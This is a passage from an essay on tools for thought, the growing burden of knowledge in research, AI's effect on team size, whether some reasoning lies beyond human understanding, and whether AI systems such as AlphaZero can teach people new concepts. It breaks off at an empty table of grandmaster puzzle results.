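The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the problem is the tools themselves. In *‘Tools For Thought’ Failure* (2024), he considers note-taking programs such as Roam, which let people link their notes into a personal encyclopaedia. Users have to enter references, repair broken links and keep everything up to date, and they still have to do all the thinking. The effort can be worthwhile for a historian, or for someone who publishes a dozen papers a year and will draw on old notes for decades. Most people never use the notes again, and Gwern says their lives improve when they delete them.

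This convincingly explains why many people abandon such programs, though he offers no data on how many do. It applies less well to passive tools in general, since paper does no thinking either and still makes long multiplication far easier. Nielsen (2015) gives the smaller example of Scrivener, a writing program that keeps research notes apart from the draft. A disciplined writer could keep them apart without the program, but Nielsen believes that having the division built in improves the whole writing process. Quantum Country avoids much of the upkeep because an expert writes the questions and the software schedules them. Gwern's complaint still holds for people who write their own questions. Even after years of practice, Matuschak finds that writing them takes so much effort that he covers only a fraction of what he would like to remember.

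Gwern wants AI systems that digest information, find connections and propose corrections for the user to approve. That would remove much of the clerical work. But if the system also does the thinking, the user may approve connections they don't understand, without becoming more capable themselves.

### Limits inside the person

The programmer Fernando Borretti doubts that even such systems would change much. In *Human Bottlenecks* (2026), he argues first that most people have no serious use for them. People who want AI to write their flashcards usually don't use flashcards, he says, and someone with a brilliant tutor on their laptop would probably read one chapter of mathematics and forget it. The readers of Quantum Country fit this description fairly well, since Matuschak found that most came to it out of curiosity.

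Borretti's second argument concerns people who do have a use for these tools. He thinks their limits are usually internal, such as their knowledge, intelligence or executive function (the ability to plan, stay on task and control impulses). Calendars and timers took him from zero to "kind of functional" in managing his ADHD, but then stopped helping, and the rest of the improvement came from medication. He compares this to Liebig's law of the minimum, a rule from agriculture that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth however much there is of the others. On this view, a better tool brings a one-off improvement, which ends when the person reaches the next internal limit.

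This evidence is one person's experience, and a limit inside a person isn't necessarily fixed. People can clearly gain knowledge, for example. Borretti points out that Claude Shannon helped found digital computing because he remembered an obscure branch of logic and saw that circuits could embody it. Borretti concedes that AI might help people acquire knowledge, and a tool that helps them retain it would ease the same limit. Even executive function seems to depend partly on upbringing. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports profound differences on standard tests between children in societies with universal schooling and children in rural communities without schools. Schooling may train the ability itself or only the skills that the tests happen to require, and neither possibility shows that software could do the same for adults. Borretti's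 case is strongest for intelligence, where he expects no change without much more advanced biotechnology.

### Successes that became ordinary

Both critics may be overlooking tools that worked so well that people no longer think of them as tools for thought. Nielsen (2016) recalls that MacPaint, an early drawing program, awed him because it could fill an outlined shape and undo a mistake. He describes such features as an epiphany at the time, though they now seem banal. Spreadsheets have become just as ordinary. Since VisiCalc appeared in 1979, people have been able to change one figure in a budget and see every total that depends on it update. Having to redo those calculations used to discourage them from asking "what if?"

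The reply works well against the claim that computers have done little for thinking. It is weaker evidence of compounding, because a tool can become ordinary after expanding what people can do only once. Spreadsheets seem mostly to be like this. They help people explore budgets and simple models, but do little to help programmers write a better spreadsheet. Plotting software helps somewhat more with improving software, since a programmer can plot how long each part of a program takes and see which part to improve.

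Version control, which records every change to a body of code and lets many people combine their work, comes closest to Engelbart's loop. Programmers began writing Git, now the most widely used system, in April 2005, and within days they were using it to manage its own code. Programmers have since used Git to build most other software tools, so it has made later tools easier to produce. No measurement shows how much easier, or how much spreadsheets and plots improved people's understanding. Git does keep the kind of dated record of improvements that Engelbart's laboratory lacked, and researchers could use such records to check whether toolmaking is accelerating. But the records would show only what programmers produced, not what they understood, and programmers can now produce a lot of code they have never read.

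## The burden of knowledge: larger teams and later first discoveries

Records of patents and Nobel Prizes go back further than any collection of code and contain more information about the people involved, including how old they were when they made a discovery, how many others they worked with, and whether they later changed fields. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has used these records to study what he calls the burden of knowledge. Newcomers who inherit a laboratory still have to learn its science from the beginning, and every discovery gives the next generation more to learn.

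Jones finds that each generation reaches the frontier of a field at a later age than the last and works in narrower specialties. Cognitive tools have therefore not fully made up for the growth of knowledge.

### Studying longer and knowing a smaller share

Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, models the choice that newcomers face. Let K be the years it would take to master everything relevant to a field, and let b be the share of it that a newcomer decides to learn. In the simplest version, the years of study are

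E = b × K.

Suppose a field takes ten years to master. Someone who studies for five years learns half of it and needs one partner who knows the other half. If the field then grows until it takes twenty years to master, and newcomers study for six, each learns only 30% of it and it takes four people to cover the field. Each newcomer knows more than their predecessors did, but a smaller share of the field.

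Breadth makes people more inventive because they have more facts and methods to combine, but it takes more study. In Jones's model, a growing economy makes inventions more valuable, so longer study becomes worthwhile. If the field (K) still grows faster than the time people spend studying (E), their breadth (b) falls and teams get larger.

The model also predicts, less obviously, that at any one time inventors in difficult fields should study for about as long as inventors in easy ones. Few people would enter a difficult field if it paid no better, and the lack of competition would raise the incomes of those who did. Career choices therefore even out incomes across fields. Since people in the model spend a fixed share of their income on education, they all study for about the same time, and those in difficult fields learn a smaller part of their field.

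### What the patents show

Jones tested this on US patents, including 2.1 million granted between 1975 and 1999 that name their inventors. He found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors by looking up their names and postcodes on a website that used public records.

| Measure | Patents or people included | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first patent | Inventors who first appear after 1985, aged 25 to 35 | 0.66 years later per decade |
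| Switching to another technology | Lone inventors who applied for their next patent within three years | About 6% less likely per decade |
| Team size | All patents, 1975–1999 | From 1.73 to 2.33 inventors, or about 13% per decade |

In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) estimated that US teams grew by 17% per decade. Team size rose in all 36 of the technological categories he examined. The age at first patent rose in 29 of them, and switching fields became less common in 34.

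To compare fields of different depth, Jones counted the earlier patents each patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Patents with larger citation trees had larger teams, and lone inventors who held such patents were less likely to switch technologies. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, and amusement device patents averaged 1.41. But the average age at first patent was about 29 in almost every category, as the model predicts.

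The age data are the weakest part. Postcodes appear only on patents that the inventor had not yet assigned to an employer, so the sample, which covers 7.5% of US inventors, contains only people who had worked independently at least once. The ages also come from less than 15 years of patents, a short period for measuring a trend between generations.

### The age of great discoveries

Nobel Prizes cover a much longer period. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) collected the ages at which 547 Nobel laureates in the sciences and economics did their prizewinning work, and added 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. The average age at a great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

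Some of this rise happened because the population got older, so there were more 50-year-olds to make discoveries. Jones used US census data to separate this effect from changes in when people do their best work. The age at which the Americans began making important contributions rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and they did not become more productive in later life to compensate. After adjusting for field and country, the total increase in age was about eight years. Jones attributes roughly 60% of it to changes in productivity at different ages and 40% to the ageing population.

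The two world wars provide some evidence that training causes the delay. Future laureates who were between their first and final degrees when a war began finished their education about two years later than others. The First World War had little effect on the age of discovery, but those whose studies were interrupted by the Second made their great discoveries two to three years later, apparently because they had to make up the lost years of study.

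Physics is an exception. The age of its prizewinners fell in the early twentieth century, reached its lowest point in the late 1920s and then rose again. During the fall, physicists were replacing much of their old theory with quantum mechanics, so young people could reach the frontier without mastering everything their elders knew. A change in concepts can therefore reduce K. But the shift towards theory could also explain part of the fall, because theoretical work may suit the young. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports that prizewinning contributions in physics were most likely to be theoretical in 1933.

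Jones estimates that later starts reduced what a great innovator could produce in a lifetime by about 30% over the century. He also estimates that the typical research worker in 2000 contributed about 30% as much to productivity growth as one in 1900, and says that later starts explain nearly half of this decline. That share seems too high, because the losses multiply. If later starts cut a worker's contribution to 70% of its 1900 level, other causes must have cut it to about 43% of what remained. On a logarithmic scale, later starts then account for just under a third of the decline.

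### Eighteen times as many researchers

Computer chips are the clearest example of falling output per researcher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They also report falling research productivity in a range of other industries, products and firms.

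This makes it possible to estimate φ, the strength of the feedback in the equation for bootstrapping, dT/dt = a × T^φ. Dividing both sides by T gives a growth rate of a × T^(φ−1). Chip density kept doubling about every two years, so its growth rate stayed roughly constant while a, the research effort, rose 18-fold. T^(1−φ) must therefore have risen 18-fold as well. Over about 45 years, density doubled some 22 times, which gives

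φ = 1 − log₂(18)/22 ≈ 0.81.

The feedback was strong, but with a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would still have taken about 14% longer than the one before. This estimate assumes that 18 times as many people make 18 times the effort. If many of them duplicated one another's work, *a* rose by less and φ was closer to 1.

The burden of knowledge is one possible reason φ is below 1. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in Jones's model a 1% improvement in technology makes researchers 0.4% narrower, and each 1% of lost breadth makes them 0.5% less productive. The burden then lowers φ by 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, which would be enough to explain the figure for chips. But Bloom and colleagues measured the decline without isolating its cause, which may instead be that the easiest improvements came first.

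### Why better tools did not stop the trend

These trends continued while learning tools improved greatly. The patent data cover the spread of personal computers and the arrival of the web. Search engines did not reverse the growth of teams either. *Ideas and Firm Dynamics* (Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang, 2026) finds that the share of US company patents with more than one inventor rose from under half in 1976 to about 80% in 2018.

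Moving into a new field also seems to have become harder. In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026), Jones discussed evidence that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less likely they were to produce something important. This penalty was greater in the 1990s than in the 1970s, and greater still in the 2010s.

The tools may have helped even though the burden grew. If a field triples in size over a generation while better books and software halve the time it takes to learn anything, mastering the field takes one and a half times as long as before, instead of three times as long. Jones's measures would show a growing burden with or without the tools. Nobody can observe how much longer discoveries would have taken if libraries and computers had not improved.

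Tools also add to the burden they relieve, because a computer that speeds up research gives the next generation more to learn. Email and shared documents make it easier to work in a large team, so some of the growth in team size may show that tools are working well. Larger teams can also understand more together, even if each member understands a smaller share.

The trends show that the tools didn't help individuals keep up with the frontier of knowledge, even when people did most of the work of advancing it. If machines now advance it faster, individuals with the same kind of tools will fall further behind.

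### Other reasons for larger teams and later starts

Funding rules could delay careers if researchers need long training to earn the reputation that wins grants. Jones replies that the age of prizewinning work also rose substantially among economists, who have little need for large grants. This evidence is not conclusive, because a few outliers make the pattern in economics hard to interpret. The patent data are stronger evidence against the funding explanation, since teams grew under every type of ownership, including private companies that don't depend on grants.

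Changing norms about credit could also make teams look larger, if people now list colleagues they would once have only thanked. But this can't explain why inventors who work alone switch fields less often or start later.

Expensive equipment often takes many people to run, which could explain larger teams in physics or biology. That explanation works poorly for the social sciences, where co-authorship has also risen since the 1950s, as Jones notes.

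The possibility that people made the easy discoveries first is harder to rule out. It could explain why research productivity fell, and perhaps why discoveries came later. But it doesn't by itself explain why people study longer and still end up narrower. Jones argues that if K had stayed the same, extra study should have made people broader.

The inference is good but not conclusive, because people can specialise for other reasons. Kim and colleagues find that about 90% of team patents come from inventors within the same firm, and that inventors have become concentrated in large firms much faster than other workers. A large firm can give each inventor a narrow job and combine the results. Longer education in a richer society and a finer division of labour in large firms could together produce a similar pattern even if K grew only slowly.

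### A sudden release of mathematics

A natural experiment can separate these explanations better than a long trend. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked largely cut off from Western colleagues. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a great deal of mathematics that was new to the West became available at once. Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields than in others, so the frontier moved suddenly in those subfields and hardly at all elsewhere.

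The economists Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis compared the two groups of subfields in 2016. Teams grew more after 1990 in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong, and mathematicians there became more specialised and cited more Soviet work. Equipment can't explain the difference, because theoretical mathematics needs very little, and a general change in funding or credit would have affected both groups. But many Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, and their arrival may have changed how people worked together. The result is still the best evidence that a growing stock of knowledge makes teams larger, though it comes from one unusual event.

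Teodoridis has also studied a tool that made knowledge easier to use. In 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a cheap motion sensor for video games, and researchers soon adapted it to track people's movements. They no longer had to build the equipment or master the techniques behind it. Teodoridis found that the device brought people from outside the field into motion-sensing research. These newcomers could do more than before without needing to understand how the sensor worked.

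### Whether AI makes teams smaller

AI could have a much wider effect because it packages knowledge from almost every field. Jones pointed out in his talk that language models train on text from every discipline, more than any person could master. The Wright brothers could design an aeroplane by themselves, but designing and manufacturing a modern jet engine takes people from some 30 disciplines. If AI can fill some of the gaps in a researcher's expertise, the researcher needs fewer human partners, so Jones expects teams to get smaller, other things being equal.

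Jones doubts that research will speed up as much as some people hope. He argues that research tasks combine like a harmonic mean, in which the weakest parts matter most. If AI became infinitely good at half of the tasks and the rest stayed the same, research would become only twice as fast. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer when people must do half of the work. In Jones's example from economics, statistical software can do a calculation in seconds that would take a lifetime by hand, but he sees no sign that economists now make discoveries ten times as fast.

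Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, are more hopeful about the burden of knowledge itself. They say that tools such as Google's NotebookLM, which turns papers into podcasts, and Gemini Deep Research, which writes literature reviews, help scientists absorb new research and decide what to read, but they present no measurements of how much the scientists understand afterwards.

Agrawal and colleagues treat scientific productivity as the product of four stages: finding questions, finding ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. Doubling productivity in one stage doubles the whole. Under Jones's harmonic mean, with four equal stages, doubling one would raise the whole by only 14%, because progress in one stage makes up less for slowness in the others. Both accounts leave an important role for people. Agrawal and colleagues expect some stages to keep needing human judgment,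 but they assume, rather than show, that such judgment will stay hard for AI over the next ten years or so.

### A forecast that teams will grow before they shrink

In *AI and the Research Team*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) predicts that teams in some fields will grow before they shrink. He cites 2026 research linking AI use to larger teams, and contrasts it with mathematics, where one person working with AI can now produce research-grade results. He argues that teams would grow because, although AI does some of their work, it also makes research cheaper, so laboratories take on more of it.

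In his model, a leader supplies judgment and attention, while team members and AI carry out the work. The table covers a field where AI could eventually do every task except the leader's. It uses his benchmark values, in which an AI task costs a tenth as much as a human one, and gives figures as multiples of the level without AI.

| Share of tasks AI carries out | Work the laboratory does | Team members besides the leader |
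|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 92.6% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

Team size peaks when AI carries out 92.6% of the tasks. In fields where people must always do more than the remaining 7.4%, such as much of laboratory biology, teams keep growing towards a stable size.

To estimate when team size will peak, Fourie assumes that AI's progress on research tasks follows METR's time horizon for software. For a field that AI can fully cover, his median forecast is early 2027 if researchers adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough, and mid-2028 if adoption is gradual but eventually complete. If adoption levels off somewhere between 80% and 100%, he gives only about a 50% chance that team size will peak at all. These dates rest on a doubtful comparison between self-contained software tasks and research.

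So far the data don't show the effect. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints and found no detectable difference up to the end of 2025 between those whose work AI could do more easily and the rest. He thinks it is too early to test for the effect, because regular use of coding agents in research began to spread only in late 2025. He proposes to look again at papers up to the end of 2029 in theoretical computer science and in algebra and number theory, two fields with almost no physical work.

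### What people must know and what they must do

Even if the forecast is right, smaller teams would not show that the burden of knowledge had become lighter. In the earlier example, each researcher had learned 30% of a field and needed three partners. If AI replaces the partners, the team shrinks from four people to one, but that person still knows only 30% of the field. No person on the team then understands the parts of the work that the partners used to cover.

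The remaining researcher also has more to oversee. In the last row of Fourie's table, the laboratory does 316 times as much work but its leader has the same amount of attention to give, so each piece of work gets 1/316 as much as before. Jones raises the related problem that AI's mistakes are hard to spot outside the user's own expertise, which is where a researcher most needs help.

AI has therefore reduced the work people must do, but it is less clear that it has reduced what they must know. A summary saves reading time, but it reduces the knowledge people need only if it still lets them tell when a result fails. AI could reduce K by finding concepts that replace a large body of older material, as quantum mechanics did for young physicists. It could also increase K by producing results faster than anyone can learn them, as is already happening with proofs in mathematics.

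Jones's measures provide a better test than team size of whether AI lightens the burden of knowledge. If it does, newcomers should make their first discoveries at a younger age, without becoming narrower in what they can explain and check for themselves. A younger age alone would not be enough evidence, because someone can publish early by directing a system they don't understand. Nobody has reported such a test yet.

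Fewer people may also learn to direct research. Junior researchers often develop judgment by running experiments, writing code and working through proofs, which are the tasks that AI is taking over. Fourie takes the leader's judgment as given in his model, but warns that automation could erode it if people learn it by doing this work. A laboratory might then run well for years with one experienced researcher and have nobody ready to replace that researcher.

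## Whether some reasoning lies beyond human understanding in principle

The burden of knowledge is a problem of limited time, since a researcher who lived for 500 years could master several fields. But machines might also reach ideas that people could never understand, however long they studied. A chimpanzee could not learn quantum theory even with 500 years of lessons, and people may have limits of the same kind.

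David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks no reasoning is beyond human understanding in principle. The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky think some probably is.

### People as universal explainers

Deutsch believes that people can understand anything that can be explained at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a universal computer, which means that it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
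2. A machine can therefore differ from a brain only in speed and memory.
3. People can add both from outside, with pencil and paper or with computers.
4. So people can understand anything that a machine can.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch used this argument against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply. He argues that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, and that people have already understood the world for centuries "with the help of pencil and paper". Deutsch thinks the claim that people lack something else amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to an appeal to the supernatural.

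Deutsch went further in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that even if aliens or machines had special hardware for concepts that people lack, people could add an artificial equivalent to their own brains. He reasoned that such hardware would be one more part of a brain, exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest, so a device that computed the same signals could do the same job.

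Deutsch concedes that speed matters for some problems. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, for example, could take longer than the age of the universe. He also says that no experiment could refute his view, because it is a philosophical theory, so he defends it by criticising the alternatives. Anyone can declare a problem insoluble, he argues, so such a claim deserves belief only if it comes with an explanation of why.

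### Tracing a computation by hand

A person with enough paper can trace any computation, carrying out one step at a time, without understanding what the steps achieve. For example, they could work through the calculations a language model uses to produce text, roughly a word at a time, without understanding why those calculations lead to that text.

Suppose a model has 10¹¹ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses each of them in one multiplication and one addition for every word. It needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per word. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would take about 6,300 years to produce one word and more than three million years to produce a 500-word answer.

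Doing the work faster would not make people understand it. If all eight billion people alive could share it perfectly, they would finish a word in 25 seconds, but none of them would know why the model produced that word, or even what question the model was answering.

A person can also understand a result without tracing its computation. The short proof of Boolos's inference shows why an enormous number has a certain property without computing the number. Conversely, a commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* says that with an endless notebook they could probably compute a huge value of a similar function and still be unable to explain the result. Another commenter says that in kindergarten they could have learned to perform every operation on the symbols of logic, but would have had no idea what the operations were for. If they had forgotten a rule, they could not have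 worked it out again.

Deutsch may not disagree with any of this. As a third commenter points out, he doesn't say in the passages from his book that being able to compute something is the same as being able to explain it. But then his argument also has to assume that a brain already has a program for creating every possible explanation, or could find one. The fact that a brain could run any program doesn't show this. A laptop is a universal computer too, yet it can't translate Mandarin until someone installs the right program. Nobody can install a new explanation in a person, who has to create it or learn it.

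Deutsch's evidence for that premise is thin. He guesses that a mind either can explain anything or isn't really an explainer. He allows that there could be levels in between, and says only that he knows of no plausible argument for them.

### Memory on paper and memory in the head

External memory is also a poor substitute for a person's own. If each of the model's parameters takes 16 bits, they total 1.6 × 10¹² bits. At 10 bits per second, a person would need more than 550 working lives of 40 years each to read them. Writing the parameters down preserves them perfectly, but a reader can relate only a few to one another at a time. Even if no single parameter is hard to understand, this difference of degree becomes a practical limit on human understanding.

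Building the extra memory into the brain might get around this. The commenter who remembered kindergarten accepts that, with hardware that blended smoothly into their thinking, a future version of themselves might understand anything, but adds that this future self still might not be able to explain it to the present one.

Deutsch uses "in principle" broadly. He told Patel that an ape could probably be given a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons, though he thinks doing so would be highly immoral. By that standard, Rees's chimpanzee could in principle understand quantum theory too. Deutsch's argument therefore gives some reason to think that people could become beings who understand whatever machines understand, but much less reason to think that they can do so with their current brains, as they would need to if they had to oversee machines now.

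### Minds with blind spots

McGinn defined the opposing view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't be extended to understand that theory. He writes that monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. Electrons are presumably beyond a monkey's understanding, but they are still real. McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with a species that can understand everything.

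To show what closure might feel like, McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but it could never explain the melting because it could never form the idea of an atom. He thinks people are in this position with consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, but people can't form the concept of that property.

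Part of McGinn's case concerns bats, which navigate by echoes. A full theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience. McGinn argues that nobody could understand this theory without grasping what the experience is like, and that people can't grasp it, just as someone born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red. The first claim is open to doubt, since a theory might explain why certain brain activity produces an experience without conveying what that experience is like.

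Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them. Chomsky (2020) argues that the properties that give the mind its great scope should also limit it. He usually compares this with language. Children learn a language from scattered examples because, in his view, their minds are built to expect certain kinds of grammar, so they would struggle with a very different kind. According to *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021), he suggests that people have a comparable faculty for forming scientific theories, and that scientists' tendency to converge on the same answers is a sign of it.

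### Objections to cognitive closure

McGinn's version of cognitive closure holds that consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation, which humans can't grasp but a different kind of mind might find easy. Deutsch objects that closure appeals to the supernatural, but this doesn't apply to McGinn's view, because something can be natural even if some minds can't understand it, as electrons are beyond the understanding of monkeys.

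Deutsch's demand for an explanation of the limit is harder to meet. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that people evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But people didn't evolve to understand calculus or the insides of stars either, and they have managed both. Evolution makes some limit likely but doesn't show where it is.

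Long failure to solve a problem is also weak evidence that it lies beyond human understanding, as McGinn admits. He notes that the philosopher John Locke thought people would never have a true science of matter, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong. Someone in the seventeenth century could not have known whether a problem was permanently beyond people or needed another 200 years and new mathematics.

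Another difficulty is that McGinn's definition leaves open whether tools count. He notes that no species can perceive every property of the world, "without artificial instrumentation anyway". People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can photograph it. If a notation can similarly help people grasp concepts they otherwise couldn't, then the limits of an unaided mind are a poor guide to those of a person with good tools. A notation is more likely to do this for structures that people can break into familiar parts than for a concept that has none.

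In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding, being able to state a true theory and being able to make intuitive sense of it. People can make perfect sense of a false theory, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, and they could have a true theory that never makes intuitive sense to them. McGinn claims that people can't even state the true theory of consciousness, but his arguments are about how baffling they find it.

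Newton's theory of gravity may be one that people could state before it made sense to them. He could calculate gravity's effects precisely, but thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space. According to an essay on Chomsky's website, Newton looked for a way to overcome this absurdity for the rest of his life. Physicists could still explain the tides with his theory, apply it to new planets and eventually notice where it failed. They had most of what comprehension requires, even though they didn't feel that gravity made sense.

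Vlerick and Boudry's distinction is reassuring about science but less so about machines. If an AI system wrote down a true theory that people could state and test but not grasp, the theory would not be closed to them in McGinn's sense, but they might verify it without understanding it.

### Possible in principle and useless in practice

Computational complexity theory gives computer scientists an exact way to describe tasks that are possible in principle but not in practice. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book, which is also a finite task but one that nobody could finish.

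He gives the example of a 1956 letter in which Kurt Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how hard it is to find out whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer could try every string of that length. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1, there are 2ⁿ strings, and when *n* is 1,000 the stars would burn out before the search ended. A much faster method may exist, but most computer scientists doubt it.

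Deutsch's remedy of adding hardware barely helps with such a search. Each extra symbol doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search for proofs only about ten symbols longer. But machines face the same limit. Aaronson stresses that the problems his field calls intractable seem at least as hard for people as for computers, so they don't give machines access to truths that people can't reach.

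A machine can outpace people without an exponential advantage, though. At 10¹² steps a second, it would finish a 10¹⁵-step calculation in about 17 minutes, while a person doing one step a second would need about 32 million years.

Aaronson also suggests that much of what people call knowledge is having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. Most people who know how to multiply can confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591. Far fewer could quickly say which two primes multiply to make 1,591, though the answer contains the same fact. His account fits comprehension well. Someone who understands a machine's result should be able to answer new questions about it in a reasonable time, such as what would happen if an assumption changed, without starting over.

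### Truths whose shortest proof is too long to read

A truth could also be out of reach because even its shortest proof is too long. In Pudlák's example, a formal system needs an enormous proof for a statement about its own consistency, while a stronger system can prove the same statement briefly. So even when the shortest proof in one system is too long to follow, there may be a short explanation that uses stronger assumptions.

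No single set of stronger assumptions shortens every proof. Suppose a formula could use the length of any provable statement to calculate an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A computer could then determine whether any statement was provable by checking every string up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no mechanical procedure can do this, so whatever computable formula sets the limit, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it. The same holds for every stronger system of this kind.

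In practice, nobody can easily tell whether a result with a long proof also has a short explanation. Obviously, 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. But when researchers write this as a formula of simple logic and give it to a standard solver, the solver tries one arrangement after another. Aaronson reports that large classes of such solvers provably need exponential time on this kind of problem. Someone who saw only the solver's output might conclude that the result had no simple explanation.

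Other results may have no short explanation. If White can force a win in chess, the only reason may be that White has a good answer to each of an astronomical number of defences. No vocabulary of modest size can shorten most long strings, so it would be surprising if every truth had a short explanation. Nobody knows how many of the truths people care about lack one.

Where no explanation exists, a machine's only advantage over people is that it has carried out more steps. The harder case for people is an explanation that is short enough for a machine to use but depends on, say, 50 facts that all interact. Halford's volunteers did no better than chance once five variables interacted and they had no way to split up the problem. Deutsch would expect people to find a way to split such problems, and they often have, but he has no proof that one always exists.

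### An open road and a moving machine

If Deutsch is right, people can eventually understand every result that machines produce. But if a research group needs a month to understand one result and machines produce a thousand a month, the group still falls 999 results further behind every month. If McGinn is right, people can never understand consciousness and free will. They might still follow everything that machines do in algebra, engineering and medicine, if their tools improved quickly enough.

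The dispute is therefore about whether an absolute barrier exists, and people could keep up with machines or fall behind them either way. Deutsch himself told Patel that having unlimited horizons "does not guarantee that we will get anywhere". Whether people keep pace depends on how quickly they can learn what machines find, and on how much of it someone can put into a form they can learn.

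## Whether AI explanations can teach people what machines have learned

A program can recommend a move in chess or Go without teaching the player anything. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) call handing a problem to a machine "cognitive outsourcing" and contrast it with cognitive transformation, in which people learn new concepts from a machine and then think with them.

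The main example in "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts describes each letter with 40 numbers instead of 4,096 pixels. To find how the network represents boldness, the tool averages the numbers for some bold fonts and subtracts the average for some ordinary ones. Adding a little of the difference to any font makes it bolder. The network also learned to keep the enclosed space in a letter such as A open as the strokes get thicker, which is a rule expert designers follow. A user who notices this has learned something about type design.

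The tool never states the rule, though, and Carter and Nielsen admit that their examples are "just barely beginning" to reveal such principles. They also describe a loop, which they call "extremely speculative", in which AI helps people invent new ways of thinking that then help people build better AI. This would be the compounding gain that Engelbart wanted, with the machine supplying some of the concepts.

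One way to tell transformation from outsourcing is to take the machine away and see whether the person has improved. Chess and Go suit this test because programs play both games far better than any human, and it is fairly easy to measure how well people play without them.

### Finding a concept inside a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched it for ideas that people don't already use. They assumed that a concept appears in the network as a direction, much as boldness does in the font tool. They mainly studied a layer that turns a chess position into 16,384 numbers. Their method has five steps.

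1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was 75 Elo points stronger, which means it would score about 61% against the other. Anything it had learned in between was probably subtle.
2. AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it chooses one. For each position, the researchers compared the numbers along the chosen continuation with those along rejected ones, and looked for a direction that told them apart.
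3. They tested whether another AI could learn the concept.
4. They tested whether the concept was missing from human games.
5. They picked positions that showed the concept clearly and turned them into puzzles.

In step 2, the direction is a list of numbers, v, with as few nonzero entries as possible (but not all zeros). It has to satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ describes a position in the chosen continuation and z⁻ describes the matching position in a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose there were only three numbers per position, with z⁺ = (4, 7, 1) and z⁻ = (4, 2, 6). Then v = (0, 1, 0) would work, because it gives 7 for the chosen continuation and 2 for the rejected one. If AlphaZero chose a continuation in order to avoid something, the inequality is the other way round.

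The student in step 3 was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. The researchers trained it on some examples of a concept and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. In the examples Schut and colleagues present, students learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

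For step 4, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if directions drawn from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than directions drawn from human games. That removed another 27.1%, so fewer than two in a hundred candidates passed both tests. "New" here means rare in human play, not necessarily unknown to people, since players may know an idea but seldom use it.

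The method is at least as useful for teaching machines. After 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples, a student network reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play. Better teaching examples therefore may not narrow the gap between people and machines.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

Schut and colleagues then tried the puzzles on four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

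The paper gives percentages without the players' names. The numbers of correct answers in the table are calculated from those percentages and the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Reported change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
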